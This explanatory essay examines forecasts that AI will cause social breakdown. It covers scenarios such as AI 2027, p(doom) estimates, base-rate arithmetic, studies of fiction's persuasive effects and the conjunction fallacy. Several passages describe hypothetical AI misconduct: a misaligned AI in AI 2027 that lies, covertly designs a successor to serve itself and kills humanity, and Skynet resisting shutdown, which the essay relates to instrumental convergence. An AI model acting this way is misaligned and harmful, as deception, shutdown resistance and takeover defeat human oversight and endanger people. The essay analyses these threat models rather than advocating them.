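# Judging predictions that AI will cause social breakdown: fiction, base rates and forecasts

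## What exactly is being predicted when people say AI will bring society down?

Researchers and science fiction writers warned for decades that artificial intelligence (AI) could wreck society, but their warnings only reached mainstream politics in 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular. That year the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, then gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The President of the European Commission repeated that warning in a speech to the European Parliament a few months later, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject.

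Other people expect something less final, such as riots, failing governments or a long decline. These predictions differ a good deal, and a fact that counts against one may have no bearing on another, but critics often answer them all at once. For example, Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology writer Paris Marx has called the apocalyptic versions a "science fictional storyline".

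### Three accounts of how it could happen

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that millions of people have read. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals the company's model, and the race between the two countries tightens. During 2027, each generation of AI helps build the next, until OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to slow down.

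AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers catch the system lying and shut it down. In the other, the race continues. By mid-2028 the AI is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. It takes over many jobs and manages the change so well that the people it replaces are happy to leave. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared successor, unaware that the two misaligned systems have designed it to serve themselves. By then most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

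In this ending, crowds never loot shops, police never lose control of the streets, and any measure of public order in 2029 would be excellent.

The same group, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project, released a second scenario in July 2026, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported as a call to slow everything down. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China strike a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo laid out five courses open to an American president:

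- Plan D, for "default", is an all-out race.
- Plan C spends some of the American lead on modest safeguards.
- Plan B does the same and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage.
- Plan S shuts development down.
- Plan A is the deal.

Even Plan A is turbulent, with only 8% of Americans still in paid work by 2036–37 and the rest living on a "citizens' dividend". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that an uncontrolled race would likely end in "oligarchy or extinction". An oligarchy would be a disaster for democracy, but it could keep public unrest very low.

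*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a catastrophe with no single culprit. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He imagines that companies learn to make AI obedient enough to be very useful, without learning how to align a superintelligence. Small accidents become normal, and none seems bad enough to justify stopping. At least three companies are within six months of each other. The step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, while five dangers grow together: war between states, deliberate misuse (such as a designed pandemic), a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and an AI that nobody controls. Everyone acts under time pressure, and each decision looks reasonable to the person making it, but one of these dangers leads to catastrophe.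 Hobbhahn does not claim to know which. He presents the story as his median scenario for a catastrophe, and thinks it plausible that AI development goes very well.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, came to a similar view in July 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) sorts bad outcomes into four kinds: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power in a few hands, and a global shift towards authoritarian states. He adds a fifth, the "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine, and he would bet on this one if things do go badly.

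Barak's worked example starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so the best systems serve only the laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Barak warns readers not to take the year literally (it could be 2035 or 2040), and he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

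None of these stories ends in lawlessness, although Hobbhahn's title includes the word "chaos". Barak's comes closest, with lost trust and volatile politics, but in his example these are steps toward a war. People who expect burning shops and empty police stations are making a separate prediction, which needs its own evidence.

### Five claims that "doom" runs together

People use "doom" or "breakdown" to mean at least five different events. The thresholds in the last column of this table are examples, because a forecaster has to pick one but could reasonably pick another.

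| Claim | What happens | How fast it would come | What could count as its having happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | Hours for most people in *AI 2027*; possibly much longer by other routes | No survivors anywhere |
| Collapse | A society suffers a large, lasting loss of population, institutions or political unity | Months to generations | A country loses a quarter of its people and has not recovered 20 years later |
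| State failure | A central government loses the ability to rule, through civil war, violent regime breakdown or loss of authority | Weeks to years | Armed rivals hold much of the country, or national ministries stop working |
| Mass disorder | Looting, violence or lawbreaking becomes widespread, and police cannot contain it for days or longer | Hours to days | Police lose control of several cities for three days |
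| Slow institutional decay | Courts, elections, public offices and news media work worse each year | Years to decades | An agreed measure, such as how often a government obeys its courts, falls below a stated level by a stated year |

These outcomes don't have to follow one another in order. Riots can last a week in one city while the national government stays firmly in place, and a government can lose its authority with little looting. Extinction would end every state, but in *AI 2027* it comes straight after a period of prosperity.

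Slow decay is the hardest claim to test, because in any year some institution somewhere is getting worse. It can also lead to the faster kinds of breakdown. In one version of the argument, many small harms from AI weaken markets, elections and social trust until a modest shock sets off a chain of failures. Someone who holds that view predicts decay followed by collapse, and the two predictions need different tests.

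One other outcome doesn't fit in the table. Humans could permanently lose control to AI systems, or to a small group of people who command them, while the trains keep running and the shops stay full. Many researchers count this as doom, though it would not look like breakdown.

### What p(doom) measures

Researchers often express their worries about AI as a single number, p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for general readers, defines it as someone's best guess at how likely AI is to cause doomsday or another existential catastrophe. It adds that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It then lists estimates by well-known people, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 10%–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic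 outcome", which may be a good deal broader than extinction, so the two estimates may concern different events even though the numbers are similar.

How "doom" is defined can affect an estimate more than who makes it. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano broke his estimate into parts, which the forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover at some point, and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for only 11 of those 20 percentage points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, accounted for the other nine. His broadest figure, 46%, was the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within those ten years. A journalist could correctly quote Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%,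 22% or 46%, depending on the definition.

Differing time periods cause the same problem. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 put the odds at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from going about life normally. That covers death, enslavement, and collateral damage such as a major war. Wennerberg also cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The two estimates cover different outcomes as well as different periods, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which of them is more worried.

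### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a story of how events might unfold, with or without a probability. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. To be useful later, a forecast also needs resolution criteria, a written test for whether the event has happened.

Scenarios can be useful without being likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers five for stress-testing policy. In one, investors lose patience and stop funding giant AI projects. A government can ask whether its plans would still work in that scenario without believing it will happen.

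*AI 2027* is somewhere between the two, since it has dates and numbers as well as a plot. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned. The year 2027 was close to the single year that the team as a whole thought most likely. They were less sure of the finer details, and Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story. The team also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

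Readers therefore need to know which part of a scenario someone is defending. A sceptical blog post, *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), calls the story an unlikely worst case, finds its basic elements individually plausible, and suggests adding 20 years to the timetable. Changing the date changes the claim, because if people are alive and well in 2031, the racing ending will have failed as a forecast, but the version with 20 extra years could still come true.

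Bareis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove or disprove these AI futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is fair for a story with no date or clear ending, but too strong for a claim such as "police will lose control of at least three large American cities for three days before 2031", which anyone could check in January 2031. A forecast about human extinction by a given date can be scored only if people survive past that date.

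### Base rates, and turning a rate into a probability

Forecasts usually start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened among comparable cases or over a stretch of time. The past cases used for the comparison are called the reference class. Starting from the base rate is called taking the outside view, while starting from the causes and details of the case at hand is called taking the inside view. If the question is whether a country will fall into civil war within ten years, the outside view starts with the share of similar countries where that happened, and the inside view starts with this country's army, finances and internal disputes. Most careful forecasters use both, adjusting the base rate for whatever is unusual about the case.

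What is being predicted depends a lot on the reference class. Jacob Steinhardt uses two in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. One is events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and the other is extinctions of species. Both are reasonable for estimating the risk of a global disaster, but a plague that kills one person in a hundred is very different from the extinction of a species.

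Base rates often come as "once in so many years", while forecasts ask about a fixed period. The link between them is the hazard rate, written λ, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cut a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without the event is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, the result approaches exp(−λt). The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

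P = 1 − exp(−λt)

For an event that happens once in 50 years on average, λ is 0.02 a year. Over ten years λt is 0.2, and P is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. (Adding 2% ten times gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two events twice.) Over 50 years the chance is about 63%, so more than a third of 50-year periods would pass without the event. A person could live through one of these periods and wrongly conclude that the event never happens.

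The formula also works backwards. A 10% chance within a decade corresponds to a rate of about 0.0105 a year, or once in 95 years, which makes a claim about AI easier to compare with a historical record. The formula also helps with a puzzle Lifland raised about writing scenarios. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something wild. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include a wild event, yet the chance of at least one within three years is about two in three.

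All of this assumes that the rate stays constant, which people who expect AI to cause breakdown usually deny. If AI tripled the rate of the once-in-50-years event, its chance within ten years would rise from 18% to about 45%. We can't use the formula to tell whether AI will do so, but we can use it to calculate how large an effect someone must believe in to reach a given forecast.

### Why evidence about disorder says little about extinction

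Mass disorder depends on how people behave when they lose police protection, electricity or wages. In *AI 2027*, human extinction depends on whether an AI would try to get rid of humans, could build a weapon that kills nearly everyone, and could survive without them afterwards. People staying calm in a blackout would not change any of these conditions. There are also no past human extinctions to study, so Steinhardt relies on those of other species.

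Disorder could still contribute to extinction indirectly, by weakening a government that ought to be supervising AI or by pushing frightened leaders towards war, much as public anger helps to start the chain of events in Barak's example. Suppose, for illustration, that mass disorder has a 10% chance of happening, and that the chance of extinction is 4% if it happens and 2% if it does not. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 4% plus 0.9 × 2%, or 2.2%. If historical research persuades someone to halve their estimate of the chance of disorder to 5%, their estimate of the chance of extinction falls only to 2.1%.

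The effect is bigger if disorder makes extinction far more likely. With a 40% chance of extinction given disorder, instead of 4%, the same research would cut the overall chance of extinction from 5.8% to 3.9%. But anyone who believes disorder is that dangerous needs to explain how riots would lead to everyone's death, and neither Hobbhahn nor Barak does.

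## How does fiction shape what people expect from AI and from disasters?

Critics such as Paris Marx suggest that predictions of AI doom come more from science fiction than from evidence. Researchers can test one part of that claim, which is whether stories change what people believe. Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments comparing the beliefs of people who watch, hear or read a story with those of people who don't. Stories change beliefs in these experiments, usually by a small amount. Far fewer experiments deal with AI.

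### How much a story changes people's minds

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of these, researchers compared people who watched or heard a story with people who got no message or an unrelated one. On average, the story moved people towards its message by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Stories made purely to entertain had about the same effect as stories made to educate, so a Hollywood film may change minds without anyone intending it to.

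The setting seems to matter a lot. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories, where participants have little choice but to watch, and only 0.11 in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary life. The interval for the field experiments includes zero. Effects also shrank over time in nearly every study that measured them in both the short and long term. A single film seen ten years ago probably has little effect on its own now, but most people have seen more than one film about a rogue machine.

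Older reviews also found modest effects. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it, across 37 studies and 7,376 people. Squaring that correlation shows that exposure accounted for about 3% of the variation in beliefs. Results were mixed on whether it mattered that a story was fictional. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a smaller correlation of 0.063 and no significant effect for printed stories.

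It is also unclear whether stories persuade better than plain information. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message of the same content, and these showed no reliable difference. If that result holds up, a lecture on AI risk could persuade as large a share of its audience as a film does, and the film's advantage would be that millions of people choose to watch it.

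### Why a story might lower people's guard

The best-known explanation is "transportation", the psychologists' term for being absorbed in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a scale to measure it, covering mental images, emotion and attention. In their first experiment, with 97 people, those who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's. The idea is that people busy picturing events and worrying about the characters have little attention left for arguing back. Green and Appel (2024) list this reduced resistance to persuasion among the likely results of transportation. However, researchers can't easily assign people at random to become absorbed, and some people may become absorbed more easily because they already agree with the story.

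A second explanation is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The political scientist Drezner applies this to AI in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argues that because history contains very few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world, both experts and ordinary citizens think of vivid fictional ones instead. This is plausible, but Drezner did not run an experiment to test it.

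### Violent television and dystopian films

Both explanations concern what happens during or soon after a story, while cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed in the 1970s, concerns what happens over years. Its central claim is that people who watch a lot of television slowly come to see the real world as more like the one on screen. On American prime-time television, crime was at least ten times as common as in reality, and there were five or six acts of physical violence an hour, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*.

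Gerbner found that heavy television viewers were more suspicious of other people's motives, an outlook he called the "mean world syndrome". They also thought that about 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers guessed 1%, according to A First Look, a website on communication theory. But the overall relationship is weak. Morgan and Shanahan combined 20 years of findings and got an average correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Later estimates are similar. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because living in a dangerous neighbourhood may make someone fear crime and also stay in and watch more television.

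A weak effect on hundreds of millions of viewers could still shift public opinion a little, and it might help explain why so many people expect panic and looting after a disaster. It does not show that a particular person fears breakdown because of what they watched.

Dystopian fiction has increased support for violent political action in experiments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people. In the first, which Jones and Paris describe in Good Authority, a politics website, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent* and then watched scenes from the film. Their support for violent political action was about eight percentage points higher than that of people who had seen nothing. In the second, violent clips from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which have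 no dystopian politics, produced no significant change. In the third, news reports about real anti-government protests in Thailand had little effect, while dystopian fiction again raised support for violence by seven or eight points.

Jones and Paris found no sign that these stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. Participants changed their minds about when rebellion is justified, which is different from how likely they thought it was. Jones and Paris also consider it highly unlikely that dystopian fiction alone would cause unrest, which depends much more on grievances, resources and opportunity.

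### What changes people's beliefs about AI

Only a few experiments have tested how AI films affect people's expectations. The best recent experiments on expectations about AI use headlines or articles instead. There is also very little research on how scenarios such as *AI 2027* affect their readers.

The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. When the researchers used a ten-point scale, the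 effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Whichever headlines they saw, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones. Many experts complain that stories about superintelligence distract the public. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewees traced the dominant stories to Hollywood and said that these stories draw attention away from what AI can do now. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this kind of distraction.

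Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. Results were inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the predictions discussed here. The study compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. It also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain some of that change. The finding about AI's effect on society is more reliable because readers answered the same question both times. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI in two versions, and using human-like terms such as "think" in one version made little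 difference.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students either *Robot and Frank*, a feature film about an ageing jewel thief and his household robot, or a feature film with no robots. Those who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what such machines could do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference remained two weeks later. They were no more willing overall to use a robot themselves, although a study this small could easily miss a modest change. The robot in the film is friendly, so the result may not apply to films about killer machines.

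In a survey they describe in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of weapons that choose their own targets. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition, and neither did asking about the films first. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they had just answered questions about it. But people choose what they watch, and those who already distrust machines may enjoy these films more.

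*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) helps explain these results by separating what people can imagine from what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. Fifty mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Most could describe a terrible future in detail but struggled to be specific about a good one.

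Yet most of these students did not expect the terrible future to happen. They thought films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they often placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. Students in the later group relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to gloomy films. The sample was small and unusually well educated, but the interviews suggest that a person can think of *The Terminator* when talking about AI without treating it as a forecast.

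Vicsek and Pinter also point to the opposite risk, that people may dismiss a genuine danger because it sounds like a film plot. Frightening messages may also have limited practical effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

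### When fiction reaches decision-makers

Averages across the public could hide a large effect on a few powerful people. In June 1983, for example, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether this could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that set national policy for protecting government computers and communications.

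The film led Reagan to ask a question, and his officials then checked the answer, so the United States did not base a security policy on a fantasy. Kaplan also reports that the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had warned about the weaknesses of networked computers in 1967.

In other cases, fiction's influence is harder to separate from other causes. Jones and Paris mention research by J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave, who found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers influenced foreign policy under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. In an interview quoted by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord credits the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to build political support for asteroid defence. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, which might have been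 enough to build that support without the films. Fiction can also lead officials to focus on the wrong problem. American defence officials refer to popular culture when explaining military AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* warns that talk of Terminators may hide more ordinary uses, such as data analysis.

Investors also encountered fiction about AI in February 2026, when a small firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is written as a memo from June 2028 and describes how AI replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. In the story, American unemployment passes 10% and share prices fall by more than a third. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day American shares fell, and several companies that appear in the memo, including DoorDash and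 American Express, had especially large falls.

Investors were also worried about new tariffs that day, so it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to the memo. Those who sold because of the memo may not have believed its story, since a trader who thinks it is nonsense but expects others to panic still has a good reason to sell first. A story can therefore move a market even if few people find it convincing.

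### The argument over *The Terminator*

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. Many people who campaign about AI risk wish others would stop bringing it up. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI had a Terminator in it. She objects that the film leads people to imagine a scheming, malevolent machine, while real AI systems have no malice.

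The journalist Kelsey Piper, who has written a good deal about AI risk, has said that the comparison with fiction damaged the field because people picture robots that hate humanity and find the idea ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2018. They worry about a system that harms people while pursuing some other goal.

Skluug, who collects these remarks, replies that the critics have misremembered the film. In the first film, Skynet attacks because it decides that all humans are a threat, not because it hates them. In the second, it attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This resembles an argument that safety researchers make, called instrumental convergence, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Skluug thinks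 that campaigners deny the likeness mainly because they are afraid of sounding silly. He considers this dishonest and also bad strategy, because an audience that hears "it's nothing like *The Terminator*", followed by an account of machines killing everyone, will be confused.

Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but the films differ from the serious arguments in other ways, some of which skluug concedes. The films involve time travel, and their humans fight the machines on fairly even terms, whereas humans would probably have no chance against a superintelligent AI, as in the racing ending of *AI 2027*. Many researchers also worry about outcomes with no single villain, such as the one in Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*.

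Both sides are arguing partly about tactics, and the experiments don't settle which tactic works better. Young and Carpenter's survey gives little reason to think that mentioning killer robots changes most people's opinions either way. The likeness to fiction also has no bearing on whether the danger is real, since screenwriters can borrow sound arguments as well as bad ones.

### Stories in the training data

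Language models are trained on text that includes novels about rogue AI and discussions of how AI might turn on people, so this material could also influence how the models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant reduced these differences but did not remove them. This is good evidence that training text about AI can affect a model's behaviour, but the models were small by current standards and the added documents were synthetic. Nobody yet knows how much of the behaviour of today's leading models comes from science fiction, as opposed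 to news stories, research papers or the rest of their training.

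## Is a detailed story evidence that something will happen?

Stories shift people's beliefs a little, but that doesn't tell us whether the shift is justified. An observation is evidence for a claim if we would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. Audiences enjoy films about murderous machines, so studios would make them whether or not real AI was going to be dangerous. The existence of *The Terminator* is therefore almost no evidence either way.

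A scenario by people who study AI is different, because they may know things their readers don't, and would presumably have written another story if they had come across other facts. But the evidence is in their knowledge and reasoning. Adding detail makes their story more convincing, even though it also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written.

### Why plots are a poor sample of futures

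Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who dislikes comparisons with *The Terminator*, warns against "generalizing from fictional evidence", which means treating events in a film or novel as examples of what tends to happen. He argues that writers choose events that make a good story, so their plots are not a fair sample of possible futures. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that film-makers hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and nothing to take its place, because it would be dull to watch. Such an extinction may still be much more likely than a band of heroes defeating an army of robots.

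A careful reader could try to correct for this, perhaps by ignoring last-minute rescues. Yudkowsky thinks that isn't enough, because a novelist has to choose one possibility, while a forecaster can spread belief over many. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc with 45%. Honest forecasts often list probabilities like this, but nobody would want to read a whole novel written that way.

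A story can influence even people who don't believe it. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, yet people still ask about AI, "didn't that lead to nuclear war?", as if the film were a historical case. Discussions that start from *The Matrix* also tend to be about who would win a war between humans and robots, rather than the kinds of AI that no screenwriter has imagined.

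Yudkowsky describes this last problem in terms of information. Picking out one possibility from about a million takes 20 yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits. A future as detailed as *The Matrix* is one possibility among far more than a million, so most of the work of justifying it is explaining why anyone should single it out. Asking "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" skips nearly all of that work.

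The argument about selection is convincing, but Yudkowsky probably overestimates how much one film can harm a viewer's judgement, since the measured effects are modest. Reading a lot of science fiction may even help, because someone who has read about a hundred different futures is less likely to assume there is only one.

Avin (2024) criticises fictional accounts of AI because writers need to entertain and rarely have to answer for their claims, but adds that researchers' predictions also tend to do badly, partly because trends change direction. The introductory website AISafety.info suggests treating stories as illustrations instead of arguments. The tale of King Midas, for example, shows how someone can get exactly what they asked for and regret it. It can help a reader understand a worry about AI, but it isn't evidence that the worry will come true.

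### What an extra detail costs

The conjunction rule is one of the simplest laws of probability. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. This is true whether or not the events are connected. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler claim that the story contains.

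In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found people making this mistake in many settings. Their most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

They also tested 115 professional forecasters, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, whom they recruited at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also suspend relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

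The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Adding a condition can't make an outcome more likely, but the average estimate for the longer version was more than three times higher. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely an effect is if its cause happens, because that is easier to judge, and then don't allow enough for the chance that the cause never happens.

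A more charitable explanation is possible, because each forecaster saw only one version and so no individual broke the rule. The longer question also reminded people of a way relations could break down that the first group may not have considered. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the story helped the second group estimate more accurately. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong.

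Other experiments are harder to explain in this way, because participants saw both statements. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Some psychologists reply that people don't treat such questions as purely logical, and may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". But Tversky and Kahneman also ran an experiment that didn't use the word. They offered students $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up in a series of die rolls. About 65% of those playing for real money bet on a sequence that was identical to another option except for one extra roll at the start, which could only make it harder to win.

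A small change in wording can prevent many of these mistakes. When the researchers asked students for percentages in another version of the health survey, 65% gave the more detailed description a higher figure, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Readers can ask similar questions about a scenario. Out of 100 futures in which AI speeds up AI research, in how many does China steal the leading model? In how many of those do the two countries later agree to share a single AI?

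In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises forecasters to be wary of every "and", and to cut the probability by at least a factor of four for each one. That is too blunt as a general rule, because how much a detail lowers the probability depends on how likely the detail is given the rest of the story. For example, a riot in which somebody breaks a window is almost as likely as a riot of any kind.

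### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a whole chain of events happens is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, multiplied by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Even likely steps soon add up to an unlikely story:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five steps | Chance of all eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 66% |
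| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | about 1 in 3 million | about 1 in 26 billion |

The bottom right figure comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. In *The AI 2027 Scenario*, he supposes that the darker ending of *AI 2027* needs eight things to go as described, such as engineers making AI reliable and politicians making particular choices. He gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. He concludes that the chance of the whole story is "indistinguishable from zero".

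The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the chances of the others, and the steps in most scenarios aren't independent. Suppose five steps all depend on whether AI can take over most AI research, and there is a 50% chance that it can. Each step has a 95% chance of happening if it can and a 25% chance if it can't. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 39%, instead of the 8% it would be if the steps were independent.

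People may also set the chance of each step too low. To judge the fourth step, a forecaster has to imagine that the first three have already happened, which is hard for someone who finds them far-fetched. Splitting a story into more steps makes this worse. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and a critic divides it into four steps. Each step should then get about 95%. A cautious critic who gives each step 80% will end up with 41% for the same event, and could make almost anything look unlikely by adding more steps.

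Marcus gives no reasons for choosing 5%, and the table shows how much the result depends on that choice. With eight steps at 80%, the story has a 17% chance, which is too high to treat as zero. His calculation still shows that the ending of *AI 2027* isn't necessarily likely just because each page follows naturally from the one before.

### Different routes to the same end

Marcus writes that if any single step fails, "the entire scenario falls apart". That is true of the exact story, but the same outcome could still come about in another way. If there are n independent routes to an outcome, and each has a probability p, the chance that at least one of them leads there is:

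P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an outcome can happen by ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A critic could correctly judge each route very unlikely and wrongly conclude that the outcome is very unlikely too.

Eli Lifland makes this kind of argument about *AI 2027*. He told AXRP that the outcome is "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, and that the biological weapon was just the mechanism the team chose for the story. The argument is more persuasive for a takeover than for extinction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive might take very few resources.

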